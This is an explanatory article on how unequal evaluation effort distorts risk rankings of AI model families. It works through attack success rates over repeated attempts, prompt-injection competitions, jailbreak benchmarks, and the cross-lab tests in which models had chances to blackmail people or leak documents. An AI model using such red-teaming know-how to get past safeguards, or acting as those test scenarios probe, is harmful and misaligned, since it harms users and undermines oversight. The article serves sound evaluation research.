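# How Evaluation Effort Biases Comparative Risk Rankings of AI Model Families

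## What a risk ranking of model families measures, and what counts as evaluation effort

A risk ranking orders AI models by how dangerous they appear to be. The order is based on a risk score, which is a number such as how often a model gave harmful answers in a test, how many separate weaknesses researchers found in it, or how many real-world harms the press has linked to it. Readers tend to apply the results for individual models to the whole model family, meaning the models from one developer that share a name and a lineage, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

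Testers search some model families for failures more thoroughly than others. Competing attackers make thousands of attempts on some models, while others are tested with a few hundred stock questions. Evaluation effort is the work testers put into looking for failures. If a risk score rises with effort, a family may rank as more dangerous simply because testers searched it more thoroughly. No study appears to have measured this directly by comparing the effort put into each family with its score. The evidence comes instead from experiments on the separate mechanisms, and from fields such as medicine and ecology, where researchers encountered the problem earlier.

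Risk also varies within a family. In the AI agent tests in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash-Preview failed far less often than Gemini-2.5-Flash. On *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety prompts, GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of seven models, and its successor GPT-5.5 did much better. A claim that one family is riskier than another therefore depends on which members were tested. Sometimes the test prompts never reach the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a perfect safety score of 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) because moderation software in front of the models blocked every prompt. These scores fairly describe the service a customer buys, but they do not measure the safety of the models themselves.

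### The kinds of risk score

The most common score is the failure rate per attempt. On *CAREBench*, it ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, averaged over three runs of the same prompts. When testers try to make a model misbehave, the score is usually called the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which a test obtained a response that a person or another model judged harmful.

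Some studies divide successes by attempts instead of requests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Across the 13 models ranked, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate depends heavily on the denominator, since the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging.

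A second kind of score is the rate of success within k attempts, where k, the attempt budget, is the number of tries a test allows per request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition with 22 models, reports success rates at 1, 10 and 100 queries. Most models were already close to 100% by 10 queries, so there was little difference left to rank them by.

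A ranking can also compare how many distinct failures each model has. In the 2026 competition, participants got Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of 37 harmful behaviours at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro all 37. In the 2025 competition, every model failed on every behaviour, after about 1.8 million attempts in total and roughly four times as many per model as in 2026. The tasks and models also differed, so the contrast proves little by itself, but we would expect it if counts grow with the number of attempts.

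A worst-case score is based on the most serious failure anyone found, or on the result in a model's weakest area. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 models the same 250 prompts, using a testing tool from his own company, Aymara. Claude Haiku 3.5 has the highest mean safety score (86.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 is second and Grok 3 is thirteenth (68.7%). If the models are ranked by their scores in their worst domains instead, Grok 3 ties for second. It scores well above Claude Sonnet 4 on this measure and trails Claude Haiku 3.5 by one response out of 22.

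Finally, incident counts record reported real-world harms that name a product. CIOL, a trade publication, reports that ChatGPT was the tool named most often across 346 incidents from 2025. Grok, Claude and Gemini were each named in 11, according to Voice&Data, and most of the incidents named no AI system.

Capability scores measure what a model can do, such as find flaws in software, not whether it would refuse. A ranking may combine them with failure scores, since a model that fails often but can do little may be less dangerous than a capable one that rarely fails. The combined score also depends on how its parts are weighted. In the "risk ranking" of 14 models in *DeepSight* (2026), Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best overall score but the worst score on manipulation.

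### What testers spend

Attempts are the easiest part of evaluation effort to count. Effort also includes the computing power used by automated attacks and long agent tasks, and the hours human experts spend. Access matters too. A tester with an ordinary customer account encounters the moderation software that made the two perfect scores above uninformative, while one with special access may be able to switch it off. Effort also depends on whether testers tailor their work to one model or reuse a general test, and on how many independent studies have examined a family.

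Tailoring matters especially for capability scores. Testers run a model through a harness, which is the software, tools and prompts that connect it to the task. Building a good harness is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a software engineering test to compare the best agents built by outside developers with the best models in a minimal harness. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A model family without such a harness will look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

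Evaluation effort is hard to combine into one figure per family because attempts, hours and levels of access have no common unit. Converting them to money only partly solves this, since special access is often not for sale. Even if everything could be priced, the total would not be enough, because the yield of an hour or an attempt depends on who makes it, and a count of attempts weights everyone's equally. In the 2026 competition, for example, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. In each of the first four groups, a single participant had supplied all the attacks. The largest group worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

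Effort spent on one model can also expose weaknesses in another. The 44 attacks in the organisers' benchmark that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The work of finding those attacks could count as effort on Claude alone or on every family it exposed. Neither choice is obviously right, so anyone who credits effort to families has to choose a convention.

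One way around the problem is to make effort the score. An effort-to-break score reports how much work a failure took instead of how often failures occurred. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request, although it found weaknesses in every system it tested. On a count of systems with at least one known weakness, those two models would tie. (The Institute does not offer its results as a comparison of particular models or developers.)

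### When two scores are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the estimand, the quantity a tester wants to know, from the estimate, the number the test yields. If 12 of 250 harmful requests succeed, the estimate is 4.8%. The estimand is the probability that a request of a certain kind, made under certain conditions, obtains a harmful response. People who rank models by ASR want to compare the estimands, and they use the estimates as evidence about them.

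Chouldechova and colleagues ask that an estimand specify a criterion for success, a distribution of attack goals from which the test requests are drawn, and the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. Effort is part of these conditions. Let α(k) be the probability that at least one of k responses to a randomly drawn request meets the criterion. Then α(1) and α(100) are different quantities, even for the same model, and a test that allows one try provides little information about α(100).

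Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands must be comparable. They illustrate this with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If both figures measure survival after three years, they are comparable. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison is worthless as evidence for the new treatment, however many patients took part, because some patients who are alive after two years will die in the third. Chouldechova and colleagues found an equivalent flaw in a published comparison of attack methods, where one method had 392 chances to succeed per request, each a separate response, and the other had one.

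The second condition is measurement validity, which means the test has to measure the estimand it claims to. A test can fail this condition because its requests are a poor sample of the goals in question. One published set of "harmful" prompts, for example, includes a request to explain the subscription model of adult websites, which no provider's policy forbids. A test can also fail because the judge makes different errors on different models. In one worked example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected scores are 60% and 46%. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed failures on the second.

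An earlier abstract, *Red Teaming*, argued on similar grounds that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The two-part test is more useful because it allows comparisons that pass. A benchmark that gives every model the same prompts the same number of times, as *CAREBench* does, largely meets the first condition. But equal effort may still be too little. Contreras gave all 20 models the same prompts, and no two differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, even though the top and bottom models were 34 points apart.

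### Two identical models

Suppose two identical models each fail any given test with probability 0.5%, independently of the other tests. Testers give one model 200 tests and the other 2,000. The chance of at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.005.

| Risk score | 200 tests | 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 10 |
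| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | over 99.9% |

By failure count, the second model looks ten times as dangerous as its twin. A score for success within k attempts would also give the values in the last row if one model had a budget of 200 tries and the other 2,000. Worst-case scores also tend to make the second model look more dangerous. If testers find one failure in the first model and ten in the second, and severity varies at random, the probability that the worst failure belongs to the second model is ten in eleven. Incident counts depend on the number of conversations instead of the number of tests, so a product with ten times the users will, other things equal, have ten times the incidents.

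These scores depend on effort by construction, so a ranking that uses them has to hold effort equal or correct for it. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they reduce the larger sample to the size of the smaller before comparing, a step called rarefaction. The failure rate, by contrast, has the same expected value after 200 tests as after 2,000. Running fewer tests only makes it noisier, so the first model has a 37% chance of showing no failures.

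Effort can still affect a failure rate through the choice of tests. The example assumes that all tests are equally hard, but a tester who spends longer on a model usually learns which requests work on it and makes more of them. The 2026 competition shows how much this choice can matter. Participants picked their own targets, under anonymised names, and made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini finished last by a wide margin. When Dziemian and colleagues then ran a common set of up to 2,679 successful attacks against every model, Gemini failed on 45% of them, a lower rate than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, at 2.5%.

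The common set is also biased, because it consists mostly of attacks that had worked on the weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that most models had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, and conclude that the order in the competition reflects the models and not the attention they received. That seems right for the top of the table, but the order at the bottom evidently depends on who chose the tests.

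### Ascertainment bias and attention bias

Epidemiologists call the general problem ascertainment bias, the error that arises when people look harder for cases in one group than in another. In South Korea, for example, recorded cases of thyroid cancer multiplied after clinics began offering healthy people cheap ultrasound checks of the thyroid, but deaths from the disease barely changed. Doctors were finding small, mostly harmless tumours that would previously have gone undetected. Ranking countries by diagnoses in those years would therefore have greatly overstated the danger to Koreans.

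Records of AI harms also depend on how hard people look for them. An editor of the AI Incident Database (2026) describes concentrated searches of Southeastern European news for incidents the database had missed. The number of entries from the region will rise as a result, whether or not incidents there become more common.

Attention bias is the form of ascertainment bias that arises when researchers, reporters and users watch well-known models more closely. CIOL attributes ChatGPT's place at the top of the incident count partly to the greater scrutiny that comes with wider use. But this explanation combines two effects that a ranking should separate. A product with more users causes more harm because there are more occasions for it, and those extra incidents are real. It also has more people watching, so a larger share of its incidents is recorded, and only this second effect is attention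 bias. Dividing incidents by the number of users would correct for the first effect but not the second.

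## How measured risk rises with more attempts

The simplest way to put more effort into testing a model is to repeat a request. Language model outputs are partly random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the next try. Failures accumulate faster for some models than for others, so the number of tries can change a ranking even when it is the same for every model.

### Success within k attempts

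The formula for the two identical models also applies to repeated attempts at one request. If each attempt has a probability p of obtaining a harmful response, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each of k independent attempts has probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to kp while kp is small, so ten attempts give nearly ten times the score of one. As kp grows, the curve flattens towards 100%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where the chance of success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90.

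A test contains many requests, and p differs from one to the next. The ASR within k attempts, or ASR(k), is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all the requests. At k = 1 this is simply the mean of p. At larger k, the spread of p matters as well as its mean. Take ten requests, of which one always succeeds and nine never do. The score is 10% at every k. If all ten requests had p = 10%, the score would also be 10% at k = 1, but it would reach 65% at k = 10. For a given one-attempt score, the curve rises fastest when all requests are equally hard, and any spread in p slows it down. (The reason is that 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is a concave function of p, so its average over unequal values is lower than its value at their mean.)

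For large k, at least one of k attempts nearly always succeeds on requests with p far above 1/k and seldom does on requests with p far below it, because (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. ASR(100) is therefore roughly the share of requests whose p exceeds 1%, while ASR(1) is the mean of p, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### A rank reversal

Suppose that for 20% of requests, model A gives a harmful response with probability 0.5 per attempt, and that it never does so for the rest. For any request, model B gives a harmful response with probability 0.02 per attempt. The expected share of requests that get at least one harmful response in k attempts is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) for model A and 1 − 0.98ᵏ for model B.

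| Attempts per request (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| 11 | 19.99% | 19.93% |
| 12 | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 86.7% |

The models' risk ranking reverses between 11 and 12 attempts. Model A has a few serious gaps, and a handful of attempts finds them all. Model B has a small weakness everywhere, which a short test mostly misses. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on how many attempts each person makes. A will produce five times as many harmful responses as B if a million people each ask once, but B is much easier to attack for one determined person who can retry a hundred times.

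Giving both models the same attempt budget removes the bias from unequal effort, but the resulting ranking holds only for budgets on the same side of the crossing. With unequal budgets, testers can get either order. One attempt on A and ten on B make B look worse, with a measured risk of 18% against A's 10%. A hundred attempts on A and one on B make A look ten times as risky as B.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. An attacker who learns from each refusal will raise p, and a provider that suspends accounts after repeated harmful requests will end the series early. Attacks with the same number of attempts may also differ in effort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some attacks use most of their computing power to prepare an attempt, for example by running a second model that rewrites the request.

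### Repeated sampling in published tests

The comparison of attack methods that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised used Llama 2 13B Chat, an early model from Meta, and gave one method 392 chances per request and the other a single chance. The inventors of the 392-chance method reported an ASR of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for the older method. They drew eight responses under each of 49 settings of the model, used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392, and counted a success if the judge accepted that one. If p = 1%, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds on 98% of requests, so repetition alone could account for much of the gap.

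To measure the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the original 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate of success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests moved from a probability of practically zero to a small positive one. Temperature therefore changed the spread of p but barely changed its mean, which is the mechanism behind the reversal of A and B.

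Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeated requests succeed without any attack method. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 plain requests 50 times at a high temperature and obtained a score of 0.83. The requests came from a large earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, most of which scored below 0.6 on this model with about 50 tries each. The best method reached 0.88, and a single try at the plain request succeeded 31% of the time. The two studies did not use identical judges, and many of the requests are hardly harmful, so 0.83 is a poor estimate of how dangerous the model is. But it would be a mistake to credit the 17 methods with successes that 50 plain tries would also have obtained.

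Measured risk can rise this way without a high temperature. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 clearly harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 0.8, the default in their software. None had succeeded in their main benchmark, which did not repeat them. After 100 responses per request, the score was 50% with a judge that rates the content of the answer and 100% with one that only checks for refusal phrases. Some responses were incoherent or off-topic, so part of the increase is judge error, which accumulates over attempts just as real failures do.

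Rankings also reverse in practice. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly changes the spelling of a request did worse on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained model, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the spelling attack had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained-model attack on 75%.

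Nguyen and colleagues found a larger swing on Vicuna 7B, an open model. An attack that rewrites the request could generate up to 25 responses per request, while one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario could generate only one. Under those limits, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. When both could generate at most five, it trailed by 50 points. For that second comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the attempt budget may not explain the whole swing. They do not claim that their differences are statistically significant.

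In both studies, attack methods changed rank against a fixed model. The same arithmetic applies to two models under a fixed attack, but these results do not establish how often real model families change rank.

### Developers' figures at different budgets

Developers also choose different attempt budgets when they report on their own models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports attack success over many attempts, whereas OpenAI mostly reports it for a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 has a success rate of 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at 100 attempts. OpenAI's older o1 model has a rate of 6% for harmful text, so Opus 4.5 looks ten times as dangerous if its 100-attempt figure is used. Neither Opus 4.5 figure is comparable with o1's, because the tests used different attacks and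 criteria, as VentureBeat acknowledges. A developer that reports results over many attempts therefore makes its own model family look worse than the family of a developer that does not.

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that tests prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. (VentureBeat labels them as coding results, but Anthropic's system card lists the benchmark under tool use, separately from coding.) On the same benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 12.5% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against GPT-5.1. At one attempt, GPT-5.1 was nearly five times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. At 100 attempts, no model could be more than 1.6 times as vulnerable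 as Opus 4.5, because its rate is already 63% and no rate can exceed 100%. More attempts can shrink the gaps between families as well as reverse them.

Later Claude models have similar series. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on another prompt injection benchmark, IPI. The last column of the table below applies 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to the one-attempt score, as if every test case were equally hard.

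| Model and test | One attempt | k | Measured within k | If all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

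The measured rate is lower in every row, as expected if some cases are much harder than others. The difference is small at 10 or 15 attempts and large at 100 or 200. Extrapolating from the one-attempt score of Opus 4.5 would predict that almost every case fails within 100 attempts, but more than a third did not fail. Results for a single model also vary greatly with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

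The IPI results also allow comparisons at equal budgets. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, Meta's model, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Attackers succeeded between two and three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5, both with one attempt and with 15. But comparing the 15-attempt figure for Opus 4.8 with the one-attempt figure for Opus 5 would make the older model look more than twenty times as vulnerable.

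For Claude Sonnet 4.5, VentureBeat gives one figure for coding (70%) and one for computer use (85.7%), not a figure for each attempt budget. It also credits Opus 4.5 with a roughly sevenfold improvement in coding. None of the three Opus 4.5 figures is a seventh of 70%, so the Sonnet figure probably comes from a different test from the Gray Swan series. The two sets of numbers should not be used to compare Opus with Sonnet.

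### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Thousands of attempts per request are expensive, especially for a tester who has to cover many families. An alternative is to measure the curve at a small budget and extrapolate. Feng and colleagues do this by assuming that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over this distribution gives, for large k,

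ASR(k) ≈ 1 − C × k^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. The share of requests that no attempt has yet broken shrinks as a power of k. If α is 0.4, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. A smaller α means that more requests have p close to zero, and that the remaining ones hold out longer. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

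To test the method, they used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the score at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, was off by 12.0 points. It underestimates the score because it assumes that a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts never will. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but only a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

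The method's weak point is the distribution it assumes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applies the method to another attack and reports that a single Beta distribution does not fit. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. The paper therefore assumes that a certain share of requests has p exactly equal to zero, which makes the forecast level off below 100%, as model A does, instead of continuing to rise. A hundred attempts can hardly distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.1%, yet the two lead to very different forecasts for 10,000 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also reports, from experiments with mid-sized open models, that success rates do not follow a fixed power law. When the fit is good, forecasts at ten times the measured budget may be good enough for a ranking, but there is much less reason to trust forecasts beyond that.

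After release, a model may receive billions of new requests, and some of these will be far more effective at eliciting harmful behavior than anything in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, February 2025) proposes a way to forecast how bad the worst request will be.

The method starts with the elicitation probability of each request, p in the earlier formula, which is the probability that a response to it will show the behaviour. This contains more information than a record of successes and failures, because even if no response in the test was harmful, some requests were more likely than others to produce a harmful one.

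Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest elicitation probability will be near Q(1,000). If the model will receive 100,000 requests after release, the tester needs Q(100,000), which lies outside the data.

To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that among the highest scores

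log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast score, −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability.

Suppose the line gives 0.1% for the worst request in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

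Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions (the models before safety training), using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same answer. A smaller experiment with complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave good forecasts.

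An error of up to a factor of ten may be acceptable to a developer who wants to know whether a rare failure is likely to appear at all, but it can easily put two model families in the wrong order if their worst cases differ by less than that. One of the experiments resembles a ranking at unequal effort. A tester with a fixed budget can buy many requests written by a cheap model, or between a tenth and a hundredth as many written by an expensive one, and wants to know which batch will contain the most effective request. The forecasts picked the right batch in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

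Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts labeled "toxic" and found it much less reliable. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the forecast of the highest failure probability was too low. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050 prompts.

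Their analysis identifies two ways the straight line can fail. The scores may curve away from it in either direction beyond the range of the data. The test may also lack a rare kind of request that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts after release will contain about a hundred. No calculation on the common prompts can reveal these rare ones if the model responds to them differently.

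These errors differ between models, so they can distort comparisons between families. If every forecast were too low by the same factor, a ranking based on the forecasts would still be right. Schwarzer and Niekum find that only the random part of the error has the same distribution for all models, apart from its scale, while the rest varies with the shape of each model's scores. Their proposed fix, training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate, reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but an outside evaluator comparing finished products cannot use it.

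*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen requests, with a more favourable result. Its test set contains 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. It makes the forecast from a random 30% of these paraphrases and checks it against the other 70%. But the second part is little more than twice the size of the first, and nearly every request has paraphrases in both. Extrapolating by a factor of 100 to new kinds of request is much harder.

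### Image classifiers at small and large budgets

Research on image classifiers offers more direct evidence of how a model's score changes when testers extend a low-effort test. In these tests, an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. The attacker searches in steps, using the classifier's internal calculations to improve on the previous step each time. Taking more steps is a form of effort, but unlike repeated requests to a language model, the steps are not independent attempts.

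Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained vision models with searches of 10 and 200 steps. The longer searches took 41 hours of processor time, compared with about two for the shorter ones. ViT-B/16 recognised 60.1% of the pictures after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points. Over all 42 models, the rank correlation between the score at 10 steps and the subsequent loss was −0.006, so the 10-step score did not predict which models would lose the most. The two rankings could still be related, because a model with a large lead may keep it after an average loss. But 17 of the 42 models lost at least 20 points while others lost almost nothing, so a ranking at 10 steps could be badly misleading.

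Huang and colleagues found a better predictor of the later loss in the 10-step test itself. They measured how much further the 10-step search got than a single-step search, and this difference had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the loss. When they limited retesting to 11 models, choosing them by this measure found 11 of the 17 fragile models, while choosing them by score found five. A similar measure may work for language models. If a family's success rate is still rising steeply at the end of a short test, that family probably most needs a longer one.

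Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also find that rankings of image classifiers shift with the "budget", by which they mean the size of the change that an attacker may make to a picture. When they varied it, 17 models on one standard image set moved by at least five places, and all 10 models on another moved by at least two. Varying this budget changes the attacker's powers, so it would alter the ranking even if every search were exhaustive. Their separate results on search effort compare combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, the usual test suite. For one way of measuring the size of a change, the combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 of 13 models with 4,000 queries, and on all 13 with 12,000. A model may therefore look robust after a short search because the attack was weak.

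### Dangerous capabilities

The number of attempts affects capability scores in the same way, except that success here means completing a dangerous task. It matters most for tasks where an attacker can check the result, such as breaking into a computer, because the attacker needs only one success and loses only time on the failures.

Researchers who test models on writing code call the share of tasks solved within k attempts pass@k. Feng and colleagues describe a formula for it that Chen and colleagues published in 2021. If a model solves a task in c of n attempts, the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts includes a solution is

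1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that solves a task twice in 100 attempts scores 2% at k = 1 and 19% at k = 10. The formula works only if k is no larger than n. A tester who has kept a record of every attempt can therefore score all families at the smallest budget that any of them received, but needs a forecast to score them at the largest.

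On long tasks for AI agents, testers also limit the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in each attempt. The formula for repeated attempts does not apply within an attempt, because each step builds on earlier ones. Still, if the model works the same way under a low limit as under a high one, stopping it early can turn a success into a failure but not the reverse. If one model would finish a task after five million tokens and another after fifty million, a limit of ten million makes the second look incapable of it.

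## Tests, harnesses and judges fitted to one family

Evaluation effort can differ between two model families even when both get the same number of attempts and the same token limits. Before a test can run, someone has to write the requests, build the harness and choose a judge, and people usually do this while working with a particular model. Those hours are effort spent on that model's family, but the count of attempts doesn't include them.

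### Attacks developed on one model

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which an attacker develops on the system being tested, from transfer attacks, developed on one system and then used on another. Attackers develop an attack by trying many versions and keeping those that work. Those versions suit the model they were tried on, so that model will tend to look more vulnerable than an equally weak one that wasn't used to develop the attack.

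Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of the attacks a tester could write, and half of the attacks that work on A also work on B. The tester tries 1,000 attacks on A, keeps the 100 that succeed, and runs those 100 on both models. The attack success rate is 100% on A and 50% on B, although the models are equally vulnerable. Starting with B would have produced the opposite ranking. Each model receives 100 attempts in the final test, so the effort looks equal, but A also received the 1,000 attempts in the search. Another 50 of the 1,000 attacks would have worked on B, but the tester discarded them because they failed on A.

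Real results are less extreme. Responses vary, so some of the 100 attacks will fail on A the second time. The gap also shrinks if the two models share more weaknesses, and the evidence on how much models share them is mixed. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that attack models trained to break one target often do poorly against newer targets, while some strategies human testers found work on many models. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded about half the time or more on most other models. But a fixed set of attacks is generally a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed far more often than fixed ones.

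Anthropic and OpenAI encountered the problem in mid-2025, when they ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model keeps following the deploying business's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. Human testers had found the test conversations while working with specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI (2025) sent the same user messages to the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). OpenAI had expected this because the conversations targeted its own models, and it acknowledges that other models may have weaknesses the test does not cover.

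Replaying a conversation also weakens the attack somewhat, because a human attacker would have adapted each message to Claude's replies. Still, Claude's advantage may be partly real, since both Claude models also matched or slightly beat o3 in two tests of whether a model can keep a secret. The replayed conversations cannot show how much of the lead is due to Claude and how much to the choice of conversations.

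Anthropic's tests had the same weakness in reverse. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of fictional scenarios, designed with Claude's known problems in mind, in which a model has an opportunity to blackmail someone or leak confidential documents. GPT-4.1 misbehaved about as often as the Claude Sonnet models, and GPT-4o about as often as Claude Haiku 3.5 or slightly less. If the scenarios expose Claude's faults better than GPT's, these similar rates understate the risk from the GPT models. Models that avoided the intended misdeed often committed a different one, which the standard scores did not count. Bowman and colleagues therefore recommend using the scenarios to show that a behaviour can occur, not to measure which model is worse.

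A search that starts from scratch on each model avoids much of this. Bowman and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate six models 50 times each. Over about 100 turns per investigation, it tried an approach, read the reply and changed tactics. The OpenAI models were somewhat easier to misuse overall, as in the other tests. But o3, which had matched or beaten the Claude 4 models on many of Anthropic's tests, did no better than them here. We would expect this if the earlier tests had been harder on Claude than on o3, but the evidence is weak because the investigations also used shorter conversations and a different scoring method.

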